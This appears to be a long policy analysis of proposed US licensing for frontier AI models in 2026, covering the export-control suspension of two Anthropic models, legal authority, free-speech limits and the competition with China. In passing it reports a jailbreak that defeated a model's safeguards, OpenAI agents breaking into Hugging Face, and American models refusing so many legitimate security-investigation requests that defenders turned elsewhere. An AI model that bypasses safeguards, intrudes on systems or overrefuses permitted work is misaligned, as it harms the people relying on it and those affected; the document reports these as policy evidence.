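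On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved American organisations to use Mythos 5, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

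Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless requests, mainly from programmers fixing their own code. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to provide computing power for their tests.

CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That is the language of a licensing authority, though Congress had not created one. For eighteen days the United States had something close to a deployment licence for two named models, but the government had published no test for getting it.

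The episode is mixed evidence about licensing. The government acted within days of learning about a possible danger and obtained stronger safeguards in less than three weeks, much faster than a drug review. But it had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the model was still suspended. A licensing board would have had to settle doubts about the safeguards before hundreds of millions of people had access. It might not have settled them any better, because Amazon's researchers might still have found their method after the board approved the model.

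### Executive Order 14409 and the complaint about standards

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It creates a voluntary process for developers to submit frontier models for government review before release, and a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Under the order, a developer that hears nothing from the government can release its model.

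The suspension gave companies more reason to comply with voluntary requests. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen officials shut off a competitor's models after that competitor, according to Sacks, refused a government request.

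In a letter dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, whether his department had tested them to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether he had followed the process of public notice and interagency consultation that export-control law sets out for emerging technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

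On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter with nine sets of questions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They accepted that officials may have been responding to a real danger, but called their approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that it would help Chinese competitors. They asked which agencies decide, how a company can offer evidence or appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that makes a model too dangerous to offer. They also asked what law allowed officials to demand changes to a model, even informally, while export controls remained a possibility. The order answered few of these questions, and the senators concluded that the country needed a statute.

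Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion on the day of the suspension. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry, because no developer knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

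### What existing law would allow

Without a new statute, a president who wanted to license frontier models would have to combine powers granted by existing laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the laws that might apply and concludes that they cannot support a full system for licensing chips, training and release, although several could support parts of one.

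The first law on the Institute's list is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering section to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety test results. This was unusual, because officials had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of an industry. Another part lets the president allocate materials and facilities, so in theory the government could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its safety conditions. That would be an indirect licence to develop models, but no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

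The act also allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to set common safety standards or slow their largest training runs together. All these powers are temporary. The version the Institute examined was due to expire in September 2025, so a licensing system built on the act would depend on Congress repeatedly renewing the act.

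In June 2026 Lutnick extended export controls from advanced chips to AI models by sending an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The department had regularly sent chip companies such letters about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

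Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One regulates military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, which makes it a poor fit for a ban that also covered Canadians and Danes. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Both require an export. Sending a model's parameters abroad is clearly one. The "deemed export" rule also counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which could cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the parameters. An ordinary customer sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers, but never receives the parameters. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated this kind of cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

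The department could reply that access is enough for distillation, since a competitor can train another model on the answers. However, its rules do not treat sharing the finished form of a program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein suggests instead that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyber weapon. That could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is harder to justify a ban on all use, including help with an essay, on the same grounds. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

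The courts have not settled whether the order was lawful. According to War on the Rocks, Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

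Even if courts accepted the department's reading, export controls would work poorly as a general licensing system. They apply to foreigners, so a developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. They also generally exclude software that its maker has published for anyone to use. Officials would therefore have the least control over open-weight models. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company in Anthropic's position has far less protection than Hobart would have under an ordinary licensing law.

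The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it is better suited than the export rules to controlling access to a hosted model. But Congress has barred the president from using it to regulate "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify. The act is also a weak basis for controlling an American company's release to American customers, because it requires a foreign threat.

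Mark and Scher (2025) expect in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing system would need a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, judges require an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Forbidding the release of frontier AI would very probably be such a decision.

### Whether training, publishing and access count as speech

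A new statute would solve the problem of authority, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher are more confident about this than the history of software regulation might justify.

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the code programmers write and read. A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 that code could be speech. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it is published. The panel objected that officials had unlimited discretion and that applicants were not assured of a prompt decision or review by a judge. The court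 later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding, but the rules were part of the same export regulations that Lutnick used against Anthropic.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its parameters. A person can read an algorithm and learn from it, but nobody reads a trillion parameters, which only instruct a computer. A development licence would therefore be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge if it only stopped Hobart from running 58,000 chips without permission and left its researchers free to publish their ideas. A law that made the research secret would be much harder to defend.

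It is less clear whether the First Amendment covers publishing the parameters of an open-weight model, and judges disagree about how to approach the question. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan, held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive use, and that the company had not supplied enough facts to show that its files were different.

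According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling nevertheless improved technology companies' chances, because the judges accepted that some code is protected. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company argues that judges should first recognise communicative code as speech and only then ask whether the code's practical effects justify regulating it.

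An AI developer would much prefer that order. Under the Third Circuit's approach, it would have to show that people use its parameters to communicate before the government had to justify a restriction. It might point to the researchers who study open models, but most people download parameters to run them. Even where code counts as speech, the government can sometimes restrict it for what it does. In 2001 the Second Circuit, in New York, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online.

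Offering access to a model raises a different issue because customers receive text from it. Mark and Scher conclude that a model has no speech rights of its own, but that the First Amendment probably protects what people write with its help. A deployment licence is therefore more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a development licence, which affects how a company uses its machines. Refusing a deployment licence would stop millions of people from using a tool for writing.

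### What a prior restraint would require of a licence

American courts are most hostile to orders that forbid a particular publication, such as the one the Nixon administration sought in 1971 against newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers. To get such an order, the government has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It could show this for few AI models before release, because the harm usually depends on what a later user decides to do. Mark and Scher expect judges to apply this test to a law that classified AI research, but to treat model licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if the procedure is fair.

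The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland law requiring cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. The Court also set conditions for any replacement. The board would have to decide within a short, fixed period, a court would have to be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor would have to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected by the First Amendment.

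The last condition would be a problem for AI licensing, because its supporters want the developer to prove that its model is safe. The Supreme Court has been more lenient when a licence does not depend on what the applicant wants to say. In 2004, in *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts*, it allowed a Colorado city to license adult bookshops using objective criteria unrelated to what the books contained, and let the city rely on ordinary court procedures for appeals.

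A frontier licence could resemble either case. If an inspector checks whether Hobart has encrypted its parameters, the licensing decision has nothing to do with speech. If testers ask the model about viruses and refuse a licence because of its answers, Hobart can argue that they are censoring content. The government would reply that its concern is a weapon, and that the answers are only evidence of what the model can do. That reply is strong for step-by-step help with a pathogen but weak for misinformation, or for Altman's suggestion in 2023 that a licence might cover models able to influence a person's beliefs.

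Mark and Scher think a well-designed system would survive because its procedures would protect developers who believed the agency had treated them unfairly. They see little risk from the Constitution's guarantee of due process if the law states what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They are more concerned about speed, since the procedures an agency must follow may not finish before a new generation of models arrives. The First Amendment adds to the pressure for speed, because an eleven-month review or a two-year appeal would be hard to present as a short, fixed period.

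Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the agency to grant a licence unless its testers found a capability named in the statute. The agency would then have to produce evidence for a refusal, as *Freedman* requires. However, a dangerous model would get a licence if the testers missed the danger. If the agency missed a deadline, automatic approval would help answer the complaint that officials can suppress a model by doing nothing.

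### The case that a licence would still be unconstitutional

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's case in the 1990s, argues that better procedures would not be enough. It says that activists, inventors and ordinary users need access to the best AI tools to speak freely, and that withholding them threatens people's rights without making anyone safer.

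The Supreme Court has protected the tools of speech as well as speech itself. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although the tax was not based on what they printed. Mark and Scher's own conclusion that the First Amendment protects what people write with a model's help supports this argument. If they are right, officials who can withhold the model have power over that writing. The same officials could favour developers whose models gave answers they liked, and a company that depended on them for its next licence might adjust its models without being told to. China's system, which includes tests for subversion, is an example of where that could lead.

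This is a serious objection to licensing every general-purpose chatbot, or to letting officials refuse a model under a standard as vague as "safe and secure". It is less persuasive against a narrow law. Minnesota's tax singled out the press, and the justices found no adequate purpose for it unrelated to the press, whereas the government has a strong reason to keep people from making a pandemic virus. If the developer can block only a model's help with virology, customers can still use the model to criticise the government.

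The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot block only its dangerous uses, so the agency would have to permit or forbid the whole model, including its harmless uses. The constitutional objection is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, which are also the hardest to reverse. A court would probably ask whether something short of a ban would have worked. The government would need evidence that users could restore the dangerous ability if the developer removed it, and that they could not easily get it elsewhere.

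## The argument that strict rules would let China take the lead

Many opponents of licensing say it would make the United States lose its lead over China in AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the country could not have a moratorium on AI "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Two weeks later, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told a Senate hearing that she did not want America to fall behind China, MeriTalk reported.

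A moratorium stops every developer, whereas a licence makes each one wait for permission. To count against licensing, the argument needs four premises:

- Strict rules slow American developers.
- Chinese developers do not slow down as well.
- The American lead is small enough for the delay to erase it.
- Losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made the point about Chinese developers in 2023, after technology experts called in an open letter for a pause on the largest AI experiments. He said in Fox News' *Foreign adversaries are going to develop AI for a competitive advantage* that even if America clamped down, foreign adversaries "are still going to be developing it". He does not oppose every rule, and has since co-sponsored a bill that would make large developers publish safety frameworks.

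Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued at the May 2025 hearing where Altman testified that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by copying European regulation. By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Thune says in Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that Congress can set guardrails against the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

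Even some people who want AI to develop more slowly accept part of the argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, according to an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. On that view, it matters how many days ahead democracies are and how quickly licensing would use up those days.

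### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in months. They take a Chinese model, find the first American model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the time between the two releases.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. It gave each model an ability score, *θ*, and each test question a difficulty score, *δ*. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is then

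1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

so a model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI found the scores that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model came out close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

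DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) attributes the difference between that figure and its own estimate of eight months to the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, which a developer could not have trained its model to pass. On one of these, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 97 and 100. The eight-month estimate is an average, and the gap is much larger in some skills than in others.

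The gap between American and Chinese models in hacking matters especially to anyone who wants a licence to prevent cyberattacks. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the model's average score as 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the American models 28.5.

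The testers had switched off the American companies' safeguards, so they were comparing the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the attacks. A criminal choosing between the publicly available versions might therefore find the Chinese model more useful.

Before these tests, the UK institute had estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, puts the lag at six to seven months, based on a comparison of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed adds that the gap may reach nine months. Mozilla estimates three to six months.

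One widely reported figure makes the gap look much smaller. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But the best models have already mostly solved that test, with scores of 81.1 and 83.4 in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), so a better model has little room to score higher. Ahmed reports a wider gap, 65 against 47, on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. A difference in scores also cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

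Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The gap will therefore look smaller just after a Chinese release than just before the next one.

These estimates cover only released models. American developers use their best models internally before selling them, so their actual lead may be longer, though Chinese companies may hold models back too. A gap of a given length can also represent more progress than it used to. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, but added that "the months are denser now" because AI is improving faster.

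Most of these figures fall between four and eight months, or roughly 120 to 240 days. A badly designed licence could cause delays long enough to erase that lead.

### How many days a licence would cost

Suppose Hobart, the imaginary developer, finishes a model on 1 March and an agency takes 45 days to review it, a period that appears in one recent bill. Hobart releases the model on 15 April, but it starts training the next one without waiting for the review. If it finishes that model on 1 September, it releases it on 16 October. Every release comes 45 days late, but Hobart still releases a model every six months. A lead of 120 days falls to 75 and stays there.

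The result is different if Hobart needs approval before it can start training. If it trains two models a year and its chips stand idle for 45 days before each, it loses 90 days a year. A rival that keeps up its old pace gains those 90 days, so a 120-day lead disappears in 16 months. In general, if *L* is the lead in days, *n* the number of approvals a year and *d* the days of waiting for each, the lead lasts 12*L* / (*n* × *d*) months.

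| Lead today | Lead left if a 45-day review delays only releases | Time until the lead is gone if training waits 45 days twice a year | Time until the lead is gone if training waits 90 days twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 75 days | 16 months | 8 months |
| 210 days | 165 days | 28 months | 14 months |
| 240 days | 195 days | 32 months | 16 months |

The table assumes that all waiting time is wasted, but Hobart's researchers could run small experiments and prepare data while they waited. If they made good use of half the time, Hobart would lose 45 days a year and a 120-day lead would last 32 months. An agency could also approve a company's training plans once a year instead of examining every run, or let the company apply for its next run during the current one.

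Reviewing finished models can delay Hobart by more than the table shows. If the law also forbids Hobart to use a model internally until the review ends, its engineers have to use an older model to help build the next one. That slows every later project, and the delay will grow as models do more of the research. An understaffed agency might also take 45 days to review the first model and 90 to review the third.

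Rules can slow American developers, but how much depends mostly on whether developers have to stop working while officials decide. This is awkward for supporters of licensing, because a review of finished models would have come too late to prevent the breach of Hugging Face. Supervising training while it continues would take staff time and some computing power, but the chips would keep running.

### Whether Chinese developers would keep their pace

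Supporters of licensing often mention that China has its own rules. But China's filing regime does not restrict training, so it gives little reason to expect Chinese developers to slow down if American developers had to wait for permission to train.

Copying is a better reason to doubt that strict rules would give China the lead. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a report on 20 November, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, delaying Hobart's release also delays its imitators, because they cannot query the model until it is released. A 45-day review would then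 shorten the American lead by less than 45 days.

How much less is uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly used distillation from Claude to build Kimi K3, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story". He attributes many of the model's gains to its large size, 2.8 trillion parameters.

Theft would help a rival even more than distillation, because the rival would get the model itself. A licence that requires better security could therefore preserve the lead. Suppose the security work delays Hobart by 20 days but reduces the chance that a foreign government steals its newest model from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. If a theft would wipe out a 120-day lead, the expected saving is a quarter of that, or 30 days, which leaves Hobart 10 days better off. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of theft. The example shows only that a rule can delay a developer and still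 lengthen its expected lead.

Copying and theft are reasons to require developers to improve their security and check the identity of customers who send a suspicious number of questions, but they are not reasons to make a well-protected developer wait.

### The chips China can buy or rent

Washington can also slow Chinese developers directly by controlling the chips they train on. In April, after a classified briefing, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee concluded that export controls had strengthened America's advantage and that China was trying to get round them through smuggling, distillation and remote access (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026).

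The administration had meanwhile loosened those controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that the terms set in January required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and buyers to screen their own customers. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that China could import no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, and that the US government would take up to 25 per cent of the revenue.

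Mast warned that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to China, the Communist Party would probably overtake America. A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block such exports. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the bill also included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

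On 19 November Mast published the government's licensing records. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But none of the chips had shipped as of May, as Lau and colleagues note, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

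If the sales ever resume, the 879,000 chips could train about fifteen models like Hobart's at once. Hobart needs about 58,000 H100 chips for 90 days to train its model, and the H200 performs roughly as many operations per second as the H100. The estimate treats the AMD chips as equivalent. A politician who opposes licensing because it would set America back a few months has at least as much reason to worry about these sales. Defenders of the sales usually reply that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

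Chinese companies could also rent computing power from chips they were not allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for advanced chips moved to Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries, where data centres sold computing time to customers in China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

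With 750 chips, Hobart would need about 19 years to train its model. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but not frontier training, unless a developer can split its work among many separate sites. The department counts linked data centres together to prevent this. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Four days later the department put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and on six other companies in the region. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic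 leader in the House, both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, a new version of Mast's bill, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese companies use them remotely.

The effect of all this on the lead is hard to measure. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, which were "probably many years behind". Ahmed reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it lacks chips. But Bloomberg Intelligence, looking at the same year, credits Chinese researchers with adapting their models to domestic hardware, which would make American controls less useful over time.

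If chip controls delayed Chinese developers by 90 days a year, they would offset two 45-day waits by American developers for permission to train. Congress could then adopt both policies and keep the current American lead, although someone who wanted the largest possible lead would choose only the chip controls.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China imposed the same delays, neither would gain on the other. The two governments have begun to talk about AI risk, but they have not publicly discussed anything like matching delays.

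In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

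Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced a narrower agreement between the two presidents that AI should not take major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official news agency reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

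The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders at the same summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone stifle the technology. The dispute over chips remains unresolved, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

No agreement yet limits what the United States or China may train or release, so a senator who votes for licensing cannot yet count on China to slow down. The exchange of testing methods may prove useful, since two governments that ran similar tests could more easily agree to require them. They would still need a way to catch cheating, and a lead would give the side that keeps its promise time to do so. If American developers lost 90 days a year under an agreement that China secretly ignored, a 120-day lead would give American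 intelligence agencies about 16 months to notice before China caught up.

### Customers who switch to Chinese models

The United States could keep the best models and still lose customers to China. The five Democratic senators who questioned the administration about its suspension of two Anthropic models in June thought this was already happening. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office, they noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company under US export restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension.

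The rise is suggestive, but the senators did not name the company or show that the suspension caused the increase. The company may have been Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, whose new model GLM-5.2 came out the same month and impressed Silicon Valley. If so, the release could explain much of the rise. Share prices also reflect what investors expect customers to do, and they may have overestimated how many customers would leave.

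The senators' other example is more direct. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's engineers needed an AI model to help investigate. American frontier models refused so many of their requests that the engineers had to rely on a Chinese one. The safeguards apparently did not distinguish questions about how a break-in worked from questions about how to carry one out, which can look similar.

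The companies had chosen those safeguards themselves, so this is not direct evidence about licensing. But a licensing board that judged developers by how rarely their models helped an attacker would push them to refuse more requests, which would hurt defenders. The senators suspected that American developers were already overcorrecting because they could not tell what the government would object to. A board could reduce the problem by requiring companies to give vetted security teams a less restricted version at short notice, since Hugging Face could not have waited 45 days for one.

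The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the spread of Chinese models among American businesses to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. It found no American open-weight model that matched them on both price and performance. The size of the price advantage depends on how it is measured. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found Chinese models up to seventeen times cheaper than American equivalents on one marketplace, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). CAISI compared the cost of completing the same tasks and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper than a similar American model to 41 per cent more expensive.

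Licensing only the most capable closed models would do little to change this competition, because customers who want a cheap model they can modify are not choosing between those models and DeepSeek. But if a licence kept American companies from publishing open-weight models, it would leave that market to China. In its first group of recommendations, the committee calls for building an American alternative.

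The senators wanted a clear law rather than fewer rules. They argued that it would preserve customers' confidence that an American model would still be available next month. That seems right for a licence with published tests and fixed deadlines, but not for one that officials could refuse under a vague standard. Such a licence would subject every release to the uncertainty of June.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

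Suppose a licence really would let China catch up. Someone still has to compare that loss with the harm the licence would prevent.

At a hearing in January, Mast gave one reason to think the loss would be very large. He argued that because AI helps to improve other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). If so, a developer that lost 45 days now might be years behind later. The record so far does not fit this theory well. American companies have been ahead throughout, so their lead should have grown, but CAISI finds a typical lead of about eight months, and the UK institute's estimate has shrunk. However, distillation may have hidden the effect, which could become stronger as AI systems take over more of the research.

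Bessent gives a more immediate reason, calling the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. But a better American model protects nobody until defenders can use it. During a 45-day review, a licensing agency could let hospitals, banks and software companies use the model to find their own security weaknesses, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The review would then delay attackers' access to the model without putting those defenders at a disadvantage.

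An American lead also does not stop Chinese models from becoming dangerous. Kimi K3 was months behind the frontier when it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology on which people averaged 22.6 per cent, according to the think tank's report. A larger lead would give defenders more time, but anyone who has downloaded either model would still have it.

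Even a small increase in the chance of losing the lead can also outweigh the benefits of licensing. In the invented example where reviewing a model was worth $77 million after costs, suppose that each review also raised the chance of losing the lead by a tenth of a percentage point, and that losing it would cost the country $100 billion. The expected loss would be $100 million, so the review would no longer be worthwhile. But nobody has a good estimate of either number, and someone who assumes a large enough loss can use this method to reject any rule.

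Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead America would need before it could regulate the pace of development. None had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of China persists whatever the tests show, partly because people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If no lead is large enough, the argument cannot help Congress choose between a licence that causes a single 45-day delay and one that causes a 90-day delay every year. A legislator who relies on it should be able to say what size of lead would be enough and what China could do to Americans if it caught up. Supporters of a licence should likewise be able to say what harm they want to prevent.

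## Why legislators asked which harm a rule would prevent

In a 2023 open letter, technology leaders called for a pause on the largest AI experiments and warned that AI might take all the jobs and lead to a "loss of control of our civilization". Representative Jay Obernolte, then the only member of Congress with an advanced degree in AI, thought this was too vague to act on. He told Fox News that Congress first had to specify which "bad behavior and bad outcomes" it wanted to prevent.

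Obernolte made the same objection to licensing. The European Parliament was considering a bill that, according to Fox News, would make AI developers apply for a permit. (The law the EU eventually adopted does not require one for general-purpose models.) Obernolte thought copying the idea would only pass the question from Congress to an agency, and he saw no reason to expect officials there to handle such "theoretical and poorly defined" dangers any better.

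An agency could hire engineers to study the problem full time, but its officials would still need to know what counts as a reason to refuse a licence. If the statute does not define those reasons, the officials decide for themselves which risks the country will accept, and a company they refuse has little basis for challenging the decision in court.

### What Congress gains by naming the harm

A rule has to fit the harm it is supposed to prevent. In 2023 Obernolte worried most about a surveillance state like the one China is building, and about companies with large amounts of data monopolising AI. At a dinner described in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he also named misinformation and the help AI could give to "people that do not mean well". He has repeatedly dismissed the idea of evil robots with red laser eyes.

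A licence for frontier models would do little about most of that list. A government can track its citizens with much smaller models, and an expensive licence could make a monopoly more likely. A licence would be most useful against malicious users, if they depended on the models it covered. Congress also cannot tell whether a licence is worth its cost without some idea of how much harm it would prevent.

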